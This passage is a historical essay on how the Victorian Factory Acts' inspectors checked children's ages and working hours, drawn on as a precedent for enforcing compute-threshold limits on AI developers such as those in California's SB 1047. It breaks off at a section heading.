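# The Victorian factory inspectorate as a precedent for inspecting AI developers

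## The Factory Acts, their inspectors and the comparison with AI

The Factory Acts were a series of British laws that limited who could work in textile mills, and for how long. The first dates from 1802. The Act of 1833 added a small body of government inspectors with the right to enter any operating mill, and historians usually treat it as the first to have had much effect. Over the next twenty years, inspectors, mill owners and Parliament struggled over how a handful of officials could establish that a girl of fifteen had worked no more than her legal hours, including on days when no official was in the building.

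AI raises a similar problem. Governments and AI companies discuss limits on the amount of computing that a developer may use for a single AI model. Like hours worked in a mill, that amount builds up over time, so an inspector who visits for a day sees only a small part of it. The history of the mills offers some evidence on whether inspectors could check such a limit by visiting or would have to be there all the time.

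### Why the Acts before 1833 went largely unenforced

Many of the rules people remember the 1833 Act for were already law in the cotton trade. The 1802 Act protected apprentices, mostly pauper children whom their parishes had bound to mill owners. An Act of 1819 barred children under nine from cotton mills and limited those aged nine to sixteen to twelve hours of work a day, and in 1831 Parliament extended the twelve-hour limit to everyone under eighteen.

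Nobody had the job of enforcing these Acts. The 1802 Act left enforcement to justices of the peace, the unpaid local magistrates, who were to appoint two visitors a year with no stake in the mills. The visitors could enter the mills whenever they liked and were to report in writing. According to Innes's *Origins of the Factory Acts*, justices in many counties appointed visitors at first, but the appointments tailed off, the visitors rarely reported, and fewer and fewer owners registered their mills with the magistrates. Sir Robert Peel, the mill owner who had promoted the Act, was one of the few who still registered.

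Enforcement also relied on informers, who could collect half of any fine. That came to between £5 and £10, a large sum for a mill hand, but few came forward. *A History of Factory Legislation* (Hutchins and Harrison, 1911) gives the reasons. Outsiders had no right to enter a mill, so only the workers could inform, and a worker who gave evidence against his master could find no job anywhere that his name was known. Many adult workers also had an interest in keeping quiet. Spinners commonly hired their own child assistants, called piecers, and produced less yarn when the children went home. In seventy Lancashire mills surveyed for a royal commission in 1833, other workers, rather than the mill owner, employed about half of those under eighteen. Convictions were so rare that an owner could offset the occasional fine with the profit from many unpunished offences.

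In 1832 a witness named Turner told a parliamentary committee how mills evaded the limit on working hours, using a method that mill owners returned to on a much larger scale in the 1840s. A spinner with three piecers would send one of them out of the mill at a time while the other two did the work of three, so he could keep his machine going for an hour or an hour and a half past the limit. The master could then point to the children he had turned out and say that none worked more than twelve hours, when perhaps half of them had worked thirteen and a half.

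Reformers first looked to punishment. Lord Ashley, who led the campaign in Parliament, proposed fines that doubled on a second conviction and trebled on a third, with prison added. Richard Oastler, the campaign's best-known agitator, favoured flogging and the pillory. Hutchins and Harrison point out that harsher penalties did nothing to make workers complain when complaining was against their interest.

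The idea of inspectors came partly from manufacturers, some of whom told the royal commission that the law would work only if officers had a duty to inspect the mills regularly. The commissioners remarked, a little cynically, that this advice came chiefly from owners who wanted their competitors' hours brought down to their own. These manufacturers had in mind officials who lived in the district and had sole jurisdiction over complaints. The choice between resident and visiting inspectors therefore goes back to the inspectorate's origins, when the commissioners rejected resident officials as too expensive and recommended inspectors who would travel in circuits.

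### What the 1833 Act limited, and the inspectors it created

The *Factories Act 1833* applied to mills that used steam, water or other mechanical power to work cotton, wool, flax, silk and similar fibres. Lace mills were exempt. Its main limits were these:

- No child under nine could work in a mill, except a silk mill.
- Children from nine to thirteen could work 48 hours a week and no more than nine in a day. This limit came in by stages and reached the twelve-year-olds in early 1836. Silk mills could work them ten hours a day.
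- Young persons, meaning those from thirteen to eighteen, could work twelve hours a day and 69 a week, with an hour and a half a day for meals on top.
- Nobody under eighteen could work at night, between half past eight in the evening and half past five in the morning.

The Acts limited the working hours of children and young persons at first, and of women as well from 1844. These groups are known as protected persons. The Acts did not limit the hours of men over eighteen.

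An inspector would have found some of these limits much easier to check than others. If he saw a boy of fifteen at a machine in a steam-powered mill at eleven at night, that alone proved an offence. A limit is a single-sighting limit if one observation can prove a breach. The nine-hour and twelve-hour rules were running-total limits, because they applied to the total hours worked in a day. An inspector who saw the same boy at work at three in the afternoon learned almost nothing about whether the mill was obeying the law.

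Other provisions of the Act made the calculation even harder. A child who had worked part of his nine hours in one mill could lawfully work the rest in another on the same day. A mill on a stream could make up time lost to drought or flood by working three extra hours a week for up to six months afterwards. To judge whether a single long day was legal, an inspector might need to know how long a child had worked at another mill that morning, or whether the mill had lost time to drought or flood months earlier.

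The Act provided four inspectors to enforce it across the United Kingdom, which had about 4,000 mills. They could enter any mill at work, by day or night, question anyone they found there and take evidence on oath. They could make rules that bound every mill owner, and order owners to keep registers of the children's hours and send in any information the inspectors required. They could also sit as magistrates, so an inspector could discover an offence, try the case himself and impose a fine of £1 to £20. The convicted owner could appeal only if the charge was forgery. Hutchins and Harrison call this a "remarkable blending of judicial with executive authority". The Act required the inspectors to meet at least twice a year and make their rules as uniform as they could.

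The inspectors had eight assistants in 1833 and fifteen by 1845, according to Martin's *Leonard Horner*, a study of the most influential of the early inspectors. But the 1833 Act allowed assistants into only the counting-house and the schoolroom, not any part of a mill used for manufacturing. Only the four inspectors could enter those parts unannounced, and each had about a thousand mills to cover.

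Horner had been a linen merchant for about 25 years and was a respected geologist. He took up his post in November 1833, serving first in Scotland and then, from 1836, in Lancashire, the centre of the cotton trade, where he stayed until 1859. Martin reports that Horner at first assumed most manufacturers meant well, but soon decided he was wrong.

The *Factories Act 1844*, in force from October of that year, put into law many of the methods the inspectors had worked out. It also ended their power to sit as magistrates, so they had to take their evidence to local magistrates instead. Historians nevertheless rate the experiment highly. Bartrip's *British Government Inspection, 1832–1875* (1982) quotes Oliver MacDonagh, who called the appointment of government inspectors "a step of immense, if unforeseen, consequences".

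### The Acts from 1833 to 1853

Parliament changed the limits four times in the twenty years after 1833. The table's 1844 hours come from Spartacus Educational's *1844 Factory Act*, which reproduces a summary by the factory inspector R. W. Cooke-Taylor.

| Act | Who it covered | Most hours of work | Span of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1833 | Children, 9 to 13 | 9 a day, 48 a week | 5.30 a.m. to 8.30 p.m. |
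| 1833 | Young persons, 13 to 18 | 12 a day, 69 a week | 5.30 a.m. to 8.30 p.m. |
| 1844 | Children, 8 to 13 | 6½ a day, or 10 on alternate days | Morning or afternoon; both only on the alternate-day plan |
| 1844 | Young persons and women | 12 a day, 9 on Saturday | 5.30 a.m. to 8.30 p.m. |
| 1847 | Young persons and women | 10 a day, 58 a week | 5.30 a.m. to 8.30 p.m. |
| 1850 | Young persons and women | 10½ a day | Twelve hours, starting at either 6 or 7 in the morning |
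| 1853 | Children | 6½ a day, as before | The same twelve hours as young persons and women |

Martin dates the last change, the fixed working day, to 1853, while Hutchins and Harrison date it to 1850. Under this rule, everyone protected had to work within the same set hours. The disagreement is minor, because the 1850 Act fixed the day for women and young persons and the 1853 Act added children, so the rule covered every protected person in a mill only from 1853.

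The 1833 Act let a young person work twelve hours within a lawful day of fifteen. With an hour and a half for meals, that left ninety minutes to spare. The Ten Hours Act of 1847 cut the work to ten hours but kept the fifteen-hour day, so the spare time grew to three and a half hours, which an employer could spread through the day as he pleased. This made room for the relay system, in which mills worked protected persons in rotating, interrupted shifts, so that no visitor could tell how long any one of them had worked. In 1850 Parliament raised the limit to ten and a half hours of work but shortened the lawful day to twelve, which the work and an hour and a half of meals filled exactly.

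### Compute, training runs and thresholds

Compute is the computing work used to train or run an AI model. It can be measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers, or in chip-hours, each an hour of work by one specialised processor. A training run produces a model or develops it further. During the run, large numbers of chips process a large body of data, usually for weeks or months, and adjust the model's internal numbers as they go. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties or limits apply.

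In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have covered AI models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million. Developers would have had to assess their models' risks and keep the means to shut them down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took roughly 3 × 10^23 operations to train, about a three-hundredth of the bill's threshold. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would need about a month to reach 10^26.

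The Californian bill attached duties to large models but did not forbid anyone to train them. A stricter limit would cap the compute itself. Both approaches respond to the fear that very capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Both rely on compute because a developer knows roughly how much a training run will take before it starts, while nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it exists. More compute has also tended to produce more capable models, so a cap could slow the growth of capability before anyone has settled how to measure it. Large runs also need chips, buildings and electricity, which are harder to hide than software.

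Lindsey's *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), an article in the Washington University Law Review, collects serious objections to the Californian bill. Better training methods may produce a dangerous model with far less compute, and Newsom warned in his veto message that small, specialised models could be as dangerous as large ones. An early draft addressed this by also covering any model likely to perform as well as one above the threshold, but the bill's authors dropped that clause under pressure from the industry. Martin found much the same in the Factory Acts, where interested parties often got escape clauses written into a bill as it passed through Parliament.

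Lindsey's strongest point is that the bill applied only to models that exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs. The two thresholds covered roughly the same models in 2024, but computing gets cheaper every year. One projection that Lindsey cites has the cost of a run of 10^26 operations falling from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. A developer could then have trained a model well above the compute threshold for less than $100 million and owed no duties under the bill. Inspection could not have fixed this, because the developer would have broken no rule. The state agency in charge could have changed the compute threshold from 2027, but it had no power to lower the cost threshold.

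### Visitors and running totals

A compute threshold limits a running total, as the ten-hour working day of the 1847 Factory Act did. An inspector who visits a data centre can see that the chips are busy and can perhaps count them. But whether the developer has passed the threshold depends on all the computation added up since the count began weeks earlier, which may include work done in other buildings. Can inspectors who are only sometimes present check such a limit?

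The answer depends on what makes inspection reliable. If it is mainly how often inspectors are present, AI regulators would need something close to continuous access, perhaps through embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors stationed inside a company with access close to an employee's. If it is mainly how the legislature writes the limit, a few officials making occasional visits could be enough, provided that they can easily see a breach on the day. The mills are a good test because, within a few years, Parliament tried both limits that made breaches easy to see and limits that did not on the same industry, and left enforcement to much the same small group of men.

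Writers who compare AI regulation with that of the industrial age have used other cases. Lindsey uses the American Steamboat Acts of 1838, 1852 and 1871, the food, drug and meat inspection laws of 1906, and Britain's Red Flag Acts, which required a person to walk ahead of every road locomotive. Frazier (2026), in a policy brief for the James Madison Institute, a think tank, cites steamboats and railroads as examples of an American habit of trying a technology first and regulating it later. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* draws on the Industrial Revolution more generally.

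Lindsey concludes that regulation of a new technology succeeds only where it has technical expertise, central oversight and some means of adapting. The factory inspectorate met these conditions fairly well. It answered to central government and worked to common rules that it could revise, and one of its inspectors, Horner, had an insider's knowledge of the textile trade. Mill owners still defeated it in the late 1840s. The factory case therefore tests a condition that Lindsey does not list, that an inspector on site can see when someone is breaking the law. The evidence on this condition comes from histories of the Factory Acts and from recent technical and legal writing on compute, which developed separately.

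## How inspectors checked ages and hours in the mill

An inspector who met a child in a spinning room had to establish the child's age and how long the child had worked that day. Age came first, because it decided whether the child could lawfully work nine hours, twelve hours or not at all. The inspector could guess a child's age by looking, but a guess was not enough to convict a mill owner, and he could tell even less about hours that way. So he relied heavily on a surgeon's certificate for the age and on the mill's own registers and notices for the hours.

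### The surgeon's certificate

Few working families in 1833 could prove when a child was born. The state did not register births in England and Wales until 1837. Parish baptism registers were a poor guide to age because the gap between birth and baptism varied widely (Kirby 2014, *Certifying Surgeons, Children's Ages and Physical Growth*). According to Hutchins and Harrison, some parents did not know their children's ages and others lied about them. Parents produced scraps of family Bibles as proof, often with obvious alterations.

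Parliament therefore gave the job to doctors. Sections 11 to 13 of the *Factories Act 1833* laid down the procedure for a child's first certificate:

1. The child appeared in person before a surgeon or physician of the neighbourhood.
2. The surgeon examined the child and, if satisfied, certified that he or she had "the ordinary strength and appearance" of a child of at least nine.
3. An inspector or magistrate countersigned the certificate within three months. If he refused, he had to give his reasons in writing, and section 16 let the parents take the matter to the local magistrates' court.
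4. The mill owner could then employ the child for up to nine hours a day, and the certificate counted as sufficient evidence of age.

A child who reached thirteen needed a second certificate. Section 14 barred a mill owner from working anyone under eighteen for more than nine hours a day without proof that the worker was past thirteen. More money depended on this certificate than on the first, because a child of thirteen could assist an adult spinner all day, while a younger one had to leave after nine hours and also attend school. Hutchins and Harrison cite evidence to a Commons committee in 1837–38 that mills were competing for children old enough to work the full day, and that their wages had recently risen from 2s. 2d. to 4s. 8d. a week.

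The child's family paid for the certificate. Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, records members complaining in June 1835 that surgeons charged sixpence for each certificate and that children needed a new one whenever they changed employer. One member put the average earnings of the people concerned at no more than three shillings a week, so a certificate cost about a sixth of a week's earnings. Another member, Hindley, told the House that Robert Rickards, the first inspector for the Manchester district, expected the charge to make children steadier, because he thought they changed masters too often.

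At first almost anyone with a claim to medical knowledge could sign a certificate of a child's age, and inspectors received certificates from dentists and cow-doctors. Qualified surgeons were not much more reliable, since many depended for their practice on the goodwill of mill owners and mill workers. Hindley said that a respectable Manchester manufacturer had told him that a surgeon would certify a child under ten as twelve if the manufacturer said the child would be useful to him.

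Rickards responded by choosing his own surgeons, about 150 of them by Hindley's count, and refusing certificates from anyone else. Lord Melbourne, then Home Secretary, at first would not approve, and Hindley thought Rickards had exceeded his powers and created valuable patronage. The government later gave way, and the other inspectors, including Horner, adopted the system. Parliament made it law in 1844.

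Families still deceived surgeons who had been chosen for their honesty. A surgeon often could not tell whether the child in front of him was the one named on the form. *The Teeth a Test of Age*, a pamphlet that the London dentist Saunders addressed to Parliament in 1837, gives the example of a girl of thirteen who applies in her ten-year-old sister's name and then hands her the certificate. Hutchins and Harrison write that one certificate obtained in this way might be used for a hundred children. A boy in Glasgow regularly went from doctor to doctor collecting certificates, which he sold for a shilling or two each.

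Other parents dressed their children to look much older than they were, according to a speech J. S. Poulter gave in the Commons in May 1836. He said he could name children of eleven whose certificates gave their age as thirteen. Spartacus Educational's *Factory Inspectors* reproduces the speech.

In *Inspectors of Factories*, a report he sent to the Home Secretary in January 1839, Horner described a girl he had noticed in a mill near Bury the previous November. She seemed very young to have been certified as thirteen, and she had been working twelve hours a day for more than two years. Her employer was her father, a spinner with regular work and good wages. When Horner questioned him, he admitted that she was between eleven and twelve. Her certificate dated from August 1836, when she was little more than nine. The surgeon who had signed it could not explain it after so long, and Horner, who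 thought him respectable, concluded that someone had deceived him. Horner also believed that the mill's proprietor had known nothing about the fraud.

Horner caught the fraud on that visit because the girl's appearance made him suspicious and her father confessed. Inspectors had missed her for more than two years before then, and Horner could only suggest that she had been absent or hidden when they called. The certificate had made the fraud safer, because a mill owner who held one had complied with section 14 and had little reason to look closely at the child. Under the Act, forging or knowingly using a false certificate carried up to two months in prison. A parent whose child worked illegally could be fined twenty shillings, but could expect to recover that quickly from the child's full-time wages.

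The best remedy for substitution was to check that each certificate belonged to the child using it. Rickards advised his surgeons to make out every certificate in duplicate, keep one copy, and visit the mills from time to time to compare the copies with the children employed on them. The *Factories Act 1844* went further. Section 8 let inspectors appoint and dismiss certifying surgeons, and excluded any surgeon who had a financial interest in a factory. Section 9 required a mill to enter a worker's name and first day of employment in a register before the worker could start. Under section 10 other doctors could still issue certificates, but only if a magistrate countersigned them with the child present and with proof of the child's identity. The magistrate could not be a factory occupier, or the father, son or brother of one.

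### Heights, teeth and birth records

The phrase "ordinary strength and appearance" still left a surgeon to judge for himself whether a child was twelve or thirteen, and several people tried to replace it with something measurable.

The simplest measurement was height. James Harrison, a surgeon in Preston, wrote to Horner that employers and parents both had good reasons to lie and that he rarely heard the truth. He had therefore refused to certify children as eleven if they were shorter than 4 ft 1 in, as twelve if shorter than 4 ft 2 in, or as thirteen if shorter than 4 ft 3 in. Horner gave his own surgeons a similar scale of minimum heights, from 3 ft 10 in at nine to a little over 4 ft 3 in at thirteen, but allowed exceptions for unusually strong children.

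A height rule was quick to apply and made surgeons more consistent with each other. It also helped against substitution, because an inspector could measure a child again later and check the height against the certificate. But Harrison's steps were only an inch apart, and children of the same age differ by much more than that. Saunders mentions a London boy aged eight years and four months who was five and a half inches taller than another aged eight years and seven months.

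The minimums were also low. Saunders compared them with average heights collected by Fielden and Cowell, who both put the average child of twelve at a little over 4 ft 5 in. The comparison is not quite fair to Horner, since a minimum should be lower than an average, but if those averages held for mill children, an ordinary twelve-year-old would have passed for thirteen with about two inches to spare. A higher minimum would have caught more of the twelve-year-olds, but it would also have kept many children who really were thirteen out of full-time work. Parents also found that packing cotton into a child's stockings added an inch or an inch and a quarter, enough to make the child seem at least a year older on Harrison's scale.

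Saunders proposed the teeth instead. Permanent teeth come through in a fairly regular order, and he argued that illness and poor growth disturb them much less than they disturb height. He also thought that teeth put fraud almost beyond possibility, since no parent could make a child's molars appear early. To test the idea he examined more than a thousand children in large London schools. A review of January 1838, also headed *The Teeth a Test of Age*, gives his results for the two ages that mattered under the Act:

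| Actual age | Children examined | Judged correctly from the teeth | Judged too young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine | 708 | 530 (75%) | 178, by six months to a year |
| Thirteen | 338 | 294 (87%) | 44, of whom 36 were placed in their thirteenth year and 8 near the end of their twelfth |

Only 389 of the nine-year-olds had all the teeth that Saunders expected at that age. He reached the figure of 530 by counting the fourth tooth of a set as present if the other three had fully developed. The reviewer thought the results good enough to prove the test better than any other, and they do show that it would seldom have turned away a child who was more than a year over the minimum age. But inspectors worried more about passing children who were too young. The figures cover only children who had reached nine or thirteen, so they don't show how many children of eight or twelve would have passed as older.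 According to *The Teeth from a Medico-Legal Aspect*, an article of 1883, later data generally confirmed Saunders's findings.

Horner accepted that teeth were probably a better guide to a child's age than height was, but he objected that they were no evidence of bodily strength, which was his main concern. He told his surgeons that they could write "thirteen" on the certificate of a child they knew to be twelve if the child had the ordinary strength and appearance of a thirteen-year-old.

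This had some merit. The certificate form in section 13 of the 1833 Act did cover strength and appearance, and a surgeon who judged by the child's body could ignore any forged baptism paper the parents brought. Saunders answered that the Act was meant to keep children from heavy labour until their bodies had matured, which takes a certain number of years whatever a child's size. A big child who was growing fast might even stand long hours worse than a small one. The Act's wording also supported him on the most important certificate, because section 14 required proof that a worker had passed thirteen and did not mention strength.

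The government's law officers disagreed with Horner. According to Hansard for March 1837, Lord John Russell, the Home Secretary, told the Commons that they considered it contrary to the spirit of the Act to judge age by strength and appearance and disregard other evidence. Russell had ordered Horner to comply, but said he believed Horner had made the rule to prevent fraud.

Civil registration of births should eventually have settled children's ages, but it took a long time to become useful. A child registered at birth in 1837 turned nine in 1846 and thirteen in 1850. An Act of 1854 introduced registration in Scotland, and Kirby says officials there could not practically enforce the age limits until the mid-1860s. In the early English registers, registrars often left the child's name blank, and some made up births because the government paid them by the entry.

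According to Martin, Horner was still insisting in 1852 that his certifying surgeons judge children's ages by strength and appearance, and accept documents only when someone disputed the age. She thinks he probably had no legal right to do so. English children of twelve could have had birth certificates by then, but Horner had spent nearly twenty years looking at false papers. The certifying surgeons outlasted him by decades. The *1878 Factory Workshop Act* still provided for their appointment and fees, although by then the certificates it dealt with were certificates of fitness.

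### Registers, notices and clocks

To check hours, the inspectors started with the mill's records. The register they ordered under section 18 of the 1833 Act showed each child's sex, hours of attendance and absences through sickness, and they could read and copy it at any time. Under section 27, the mill also had to prominently display an abstract of the Act and any regulations the inspector chose, signed by the master, manager or overseer.

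The mill owner or his clerk wrote the register, so an entry of nine hours for a girl on Tuesday did not prove that she had worked only nine hours. To check it, the inspector needed evidence from outside the mill's books, which meant using his power under section 17 to question people on oath. The spinner who employed the girl, her parents and the other mill hands knew how long she had worked, but all of them had reasons to keep quiet.

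The 1833 Act also created a record that was meant to come from someone outside the mill. Every Monday, a child subject to the nine-hour limit had to bring the mill owner a schoolmaster's voucher certifying at least two hours of school on each of six days in the previous week. An honest voucher showed where the child had been for part of each day, but vouchers were often worth very little. Horner once received one signed with a mark instead of a name, and when he asked the schoolmaster to read it aloud, the man admitted that he could not. At another mill, Horner found the school in the coal-hole, where the stoker alternated between hearing lessons and feeding the engine fire. His colleague Baker listed engine men, bookkeepers and overlookers among the teachers he had met. These men worked for the mill owner, so their vouchers were no more independent than the register.

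Section 24 was a cleverer attempt to deal with the problem of proof. If a child subject to the nine-hour limit remained for more than nine hours in a room with machinery, or anywhere inside the mill's outer walls, the owner was liable as if the child had worked the whole time. The rule excepted school-rooms, waiting-rooms open to inspection and yards that the public could see into. The inspector no longer had to prove that the child had been working rather than waiting, but he still had to prove when the nine hours had started.

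In 1844 Parliament filled in much of the missing detail. Hutchins and Harrison summarise the sections that dealt with time:

- Section 26 required mills to regulate their hours of work and meals by a public clock that the inspector had approved.
- Section 26 also fixed the start of the working day for everyone protected at the moment when the first of them began work in the morning.
- Section 27 required a register of the children and young persons in the mill and let inspectors demand extracts from it.
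- Section 28 required a notice, hung where people could easily read it, with the times for starting and stopping work, the length and time of each meal, and any lost time that the mill was making up. It also gave the names and addresses of the inspector, the sub-inspector and the certifying surgeon.
- Section 36 required young persons and women to take their meals at the same time, and barred every protected person from the workroom during meals.

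The clock rule was a small provision, but the others depended on it. If a mill kept its own time and an inspector found it running at twenty to nine in the evening, the owner could reply that by his clock it was not yet half past eight. An approved public clock gave everyone the same time, and workers as well as officials could check it.

The notice let inspectors check a mill's hours in person. It committed the owner in advance to a timetable, whereas a register recorded what had supposedly happened on days when the inspector was not there. An officer who arrived at one o'clock could see whether the people who were supposed to be at dinner were at dinner. Workers could also read in the notice what the owner had promised and where to write if he broke his word. Horner took this second use seriously. In 1850, Martin reports, he tried to get the official abstract rewritten in language that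 mill workers would understand at once. He wanted it to include only the clauses that applied to their own mill, with the important ones underlined or in larger type, but the government's lawyers refused.

Clock and register both lasted. The Act of 1878 had a section on each.

### Who could go in

Until 1844, section 19 of the 1833 Act kept the inspectors' assistants, then known as superintendents, out of the workrooms. A superintendent could read in the register that twelve children had gone home at three o'clock, but he could not go in to check.

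Section 3 of the 1844 Act gave the assistants, now renamed sub-inspectors, the same right of entry as the inspectors. Either could enter any part of a factory, by day or night, whenever anyone was at work there, and could bring the certifying surgeon and a constable. They could question anyone they found in the mill or believed had worked there in the previous two months, and could require that person to sign a declaration that the answers were true. They could ask their questions in private, which mattered to workers who would not speak in front of an overseer. An owner who delayed an officer at the door or hid a child from him was guilty of wilful obstruction.

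Parliament also gave the officers more time to act on what they found. Under the 1833 Act, a person bringing a complaint had to give the accused written notice within fourteen days of the offence. After 1844, complaints could be made up to two months after the offence. Section 7 of the 1844 Act required anyone who opened a factory to tell the inspectors' office in writing within a month where it was, what kind of work it did and how much power it used, so that the inspectors knew where the mills were.

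There were never many officers. Martin gives these numbers of sub-inspectors:

| Year | Sub-inspectors |
|---|---|
| 1833 | 8 |
| 1845 | 15 |
| 1864 | 20 |
| 1868 | 35 |
| 1878 | 55 |

The right of entry made a bigger difference at first than the growth in numbers. In 1833, only four men could inspect the workrooms of roughly 4,000 mills. If the number of mills was about the same in 1845, the four inspectors and fifteen sub-inspectors had some 210 each. An officer who visited one mill every working day would have taken about eight months to see all of his once. Later increases in staff did not simply reduce the number of workplaces per officer, because in the 1860s Parliament extended the Acts from textiles to much of the rest of manufacturing, which gave the new officers new workplaces to visit.

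Officers also could not spend every working day on visits. In August 1838 the House of Commons ordered a return of the number of workers and the engine power in every factory. Horner wrote that collecting the answers had taken a considerable part of his time and that of all four superintendents in his district. One of them, Wood, had done nothing else for more than a month and expected to need nearly as long again. Horner also did much of the work himself. Martin notes that he, not his sub-inspectors, decided when to prosecute.

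### Thirteen children at Earby

With so few officers, inspections depended on surprise, which was hard to achieve. "Our being in the neighbourhood is speedily known", Horner wrote in 1839, and owners who were breaking the law then took steps to hide it. He made the same complaint in 1843 about mills that ran longer than twelve hours with adult workers. Their owners were supposed to send everyone under eighteen home before the extra hours began, but many were careless about it unless they knew an officer was close by.

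A case from 1850 shows what inspectors could do about this with the stronger powers of the 1844 Act. On 4 May Horner and a colleague named Jones went to the mill of Christopher Bracewell & Brothers at Earby, near Colne. The mill stood alone in an open field, away from the village, so anyone there could see visitors coming. As they approached, one of the brothers ran from the house to the mill. Horner thought this very suspicious, but he and Jones went through the mill and found nothing wrong.

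A few days later Horner received an anonymous letter. The writer alleged that Bracewell had seen the inspector coming, gone to the mill and got the under-age workers into the privies. The writer also alleged that children at the mill worked thirteen to fourteen hours a day.

Jones returned within a few days with the superintendent of police from Colne. He first examined the mill in the ordinary way, then told the superintendent to search the privies, where they found thirteen children. Horner reported that all thirteen were working at the mill illegally.

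In Horner's account, printed by Spartacus Educational, the two officers had full powers of entry on 4 May and good reason to suspect the owners, but still left with nothing. Jones found the thirteen children hidden in the privies only after someone who knew the mill from the inside took the risk of writing. He could act on the letter because section 3 let him bring a police officer and search every part of the building, and because hiding a child from an officer was itself an offence. A second visit would have been much less use if the letter had alleged only long hours, because to prove a fourteen-hour day an officer had to stay for fourteen hours or find witnesses who would swear to it. The case doesn't show how many other mills in open fields hid their children successfully and had no letter-writer.

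### What an officer could see, and the minutes he could not

Horner had told a Commons committee in 1840 that competition between manufacturers helped to stop mills from working illegally at night, because a rival could see "the lights in the window". But nobody outside could tell whether a child of ten had worked more than nine hours during the day, so outsiders could do little to help enforce the limit on children's hours.

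The limit on children's hours was also the hardest for the official inspectors to check. Horner told the committee that his greatest difficulty came from mills that worked children at irregular times that changed from day to day, which made it almost impossible to add up their hours. He proposed that mills divide their children into two sets, one working before dinner and the other after it. Some mills already did this, and sections 30 and 31 of the 1844 Act made it the general rule, with an exception for children who worked ten hours on alternate days.

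On paper this was mainly a cut in hours, from nine a day to six and a half, but it also made the hours much easier to check. Finding a boy from the morning set at work at three in the afternoon was enough to show a breach. The officer no longer needed to know when the boy had started, how long he had rested or whether he had worked in another mill before breakfast. Hutchins and Harrison see the 1844 provisions as a late recognition of "the need for defining as well as limiting the working day".

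Meal times remained hard to enforce. Under the 1833 Act young persons had an hour and a half for meals, but the owner could give different people their meals at different times. An officer who saw a girl at her machine at half past twelve could not call it an offence, because her dinner might be at two. Parliament later required all women and young persons to take their meals at the same time and to leave the workroom while they did, which made her presence there an offence.

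That worked against an owner who took away a whole meal break, but less well against one who took a few minutes from each end. Suppose that a mill stopped five minutes late for breakfast and dinner and restarted five minutes early after each. Every worker lost twenty minutes a day, or nearly two hours a week, and a mill with three hundred protected workers gained a hundred hours of labour a day. To prove this, an officer had to be in the workroom during those minutes, and someone could stop the engine before he had crossed the yard. The owner could blame a minute or two on a slow bell or a worker finishing off a thread. If the officer relied on witnesses, their jobs depended on the man they were accusing, and Martin describes magistrates, some of them manufacturers, who ignored open intimidation of such witnesses.

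The offence also looked petty, which made it awkward to take to court. Hutchins and Harrison remark that even in their own day many people regarded the rules on meal times with "good-humoured scorn", as the meddling of small-minded officials. They reply that unscrupulous employers had forced the state to adopt these rules one by one, because each time Parliament limited working hours, the owners exploited whatever part of the day it had left undefined. In 1844 Parliament required women and young persons to eat at the same time but not to work at the same time, and mill owners in Lancashire soon took advantage of the omission.

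## How rotating shifts kept hours legal on paper

After the ten-hour limit took effect in May 1848, an employer could split the three and a half spare hours in a woman's or young person's lawful day into as many pieces as he liked. Milner Gibson, a member for Manchester who was unsympathetic to factory laws, complained in March 1850 that Parliament had taken clauses written for a twelve-hour day and done "little more than substitute 'ten' for 'twelve'", as Hansard records.

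Owners wanted the extra hours because the Acts did not limit men's hours, so an engine could lawfully run all day. But few mills could run on men alone. In figures for 1850 that Hutchins and Harrison reproduce, men over eighteen made up 26.5 per cent of textile workers, so nearly three workers in four were protected persons. To run the machines for more than ten hours, an owner had to keep his men supplied with helpers, which he could do by rotating the helpers. A mill open for the whole lawful day could run for thirteen and a half hours, excluding meal breaks, over a third longer than one that stopped when its women had worked their ten hours.

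At first few mill owners needed the extra hours that relays allowed. In March 1847 only 92 of 179 Manchester mills were working full time, and the average day in the city's mills had fallen to seven hours. Trade recovered in 1849 and relays spread quickly. That year Horner counted 114 mills in his district that employed women and young persons in shifts. Most ran from six in the morning to half past seven at night, and some ran for the full fifteen hours.

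Only a minority of the trade used relays. In March 1850 Lord Ashley said that 200 firms in Lancashire used them and that the system was not established in the West Riding of Yorkshire. *Letters on the Cloth Districts of Yorkshire 1849 50* (2017) contains the accounts of a reporter who toured the woollen mills around Huddersfield and could not find one that had tried it. But a mill that ran two hours longer than its neighbours could undercut them. Owners who kept to ten hours told Horner that they could not compete, and accused him of tolerating the practice. George Bankes, who supported Ashley's attempt to close the loophole, warned the Commons that the other mills might have to adopt relays in self-defence.

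### Relays, true and false

In a true relay, two sets of workers each work one unbroken block of time, and the second set takes over when the first goes home. Parliament had something like this in mind for children in 1833. A speaker in a later debate, reported in Hansard, said that year's Act assumed relays of children working eight hours each, so that three children could do the work of two people working twelve. He said the plan had failed in Glasgow, Manchester and the other large manufacturing towns. One reason, according to evidence a Commons committee heard in 1837–38, was that mills could not find enough children. Horner found many mills that employed children under thirteen but had no second set. Their owners said they managed without children for the remaining four hours.

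Under false relays, a mill divided its protected workers into several sets and sent them in and out all day, so that no set really replaced another. Those who stayed behind did double work until the others came back. The inspector Howell called it "shuffling the hands about in endless variety" and thought it was meant to keep a full set of workers from ever being together in one room. Owners first tried this under the Act of 1833.

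Contemporaries used "relay" and "shift" inconsistently. Some also called the half-day system for children a relay system. Sir George Grey, the Home Secretary, used "relays" for continuous work and "shifts" for broken work, while Horner and Ashley often used both words for the abuse. A man who defended relays in Parliament might therefore have been defending something quite different from what Horner attacked.

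Grey gave the Commons an example of how far an owner might go to satisfy the wording of the law while using false relays. Section 26 of the 1844 Act counted everyone's hours from when the first protected person began work, and inspectors thought this forbade relays. If the ten hours began at six in the morning, they ended by half past five in the afternoon, allowing for meals. One manufacturer took the section only as a rule about when his workers had to turn up. He divided them into six sets and started them all at six o'clock. After a token moment at the machines, he sent five sets away to return at various times later in the day. One girl who lived nearby told the inspector that she went home and back to bed. Another, who had walked some miles to the mill, sat in an eating-house until her turn came. The courts eventually decided in *Ryder v Mills* that section 26 did not prohibit relays.

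### Horner's mill of 8 March 1849

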